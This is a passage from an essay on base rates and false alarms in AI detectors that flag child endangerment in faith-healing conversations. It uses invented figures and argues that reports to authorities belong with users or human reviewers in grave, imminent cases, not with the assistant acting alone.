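Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 conversations about a family practice involves a child in serious danger, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of dangerous conversations and 95% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 (5%) of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alerts, or about 2%, would be correct.

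In general, if p is the share of dangerous conversations, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are true = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented assumption, per 100,000 conversations | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 dangerous, detector right 95% of the time | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
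| Same, then a human reviewer who is also right 95% of the time | 90 | 250 | 27% |
| Same as the first row, but only 0.1% of harmless conversations flagged | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| One in 20 dangerous, detector right 95% of the time | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |

Human review helps a great deal, but the second row overstates the benefit because it assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's. Both read the same one-sided account, and the same sentence would often mislead both. The last row shows the value of looking only where danger is common. An explicit statement that a child can't be woken and that nobody will call a doctor is much better evidence of danger than a general conversation about faith healing.

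False alerts might also affect some groups more than others. If a detector treats unfamiliar religious language as a warning sign, f will be higher for small faiths than for everybody else. If f is 10% for them instead of 5%, their families would face twice as many needless alerts for the same behaviour.

Whether to act on an alert that is right about 2% of the time depends on the action. With about 53 false alerts for each true one, acting makes sense if the help to one endangered child outweighs the harm of 53 needless interventions. Urging a parent to phone a doctor easily meets that test. A police visit is harder to judge. Many people would accept 53 unpleasant visits to save one child's life, but a true alert doesn't guarantee a rescue, and some visits do lasting damage. After a hospital reported Noah McAdams's parents, he spent several months away from them. If word spread that an assistant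 reports parents, those with the sickest children might also stop describing symptoms to it, as in Justice Clark's objection.

### When a report would be justified

So an assistant shouldn't contact anyone on its own initiative. It should tell the user what it thinks the danger is and help anyone who wants to report it. If a grandmother fears for her grandson, the assistant can give her the number of the local child-protection agency and help her describe clearly what she saw. She knows the family and can answer the agency's questions.

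A developer's staff can justify a report in a few cases, which Diekema's conditions for state intervention describe fairly well. The danger must be grave and imminent, and gentler means must have failed. Human reviewers should read the whole conversation, and the company should tell users in advance when it makes reports. The father's threat to kill his daughter qualifies if it appears serious, but the reviewers should tell the police not to let him learn where she is.

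Most of the medical cases don't qualify for an alert, because someone better informed already knows. The Witness mother's surgeons have her letter, so a report from a software company would only repeat it second-hand.

The hardest case is a child whom no doctor has seen. Suppose a father writes that his three-year-old has a fever, a stiff neck and a spreading rash and no longer responds to her name, and that the family will pray instead of going to hospital. The assistant should first tell him that she may die within hours and that an ambulance could save her, and it can add that he may keep praying on the way. Many parents would go. If he answers that he understands and still won't go, the danger is as clear as it can be from text, and nobody else may know about it. A reviewer who sees the exchange in time and can find out where the family lives should call the emergency services, even though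 the user may be a novelist and the call may waste an hour of an ambulance crew's time.
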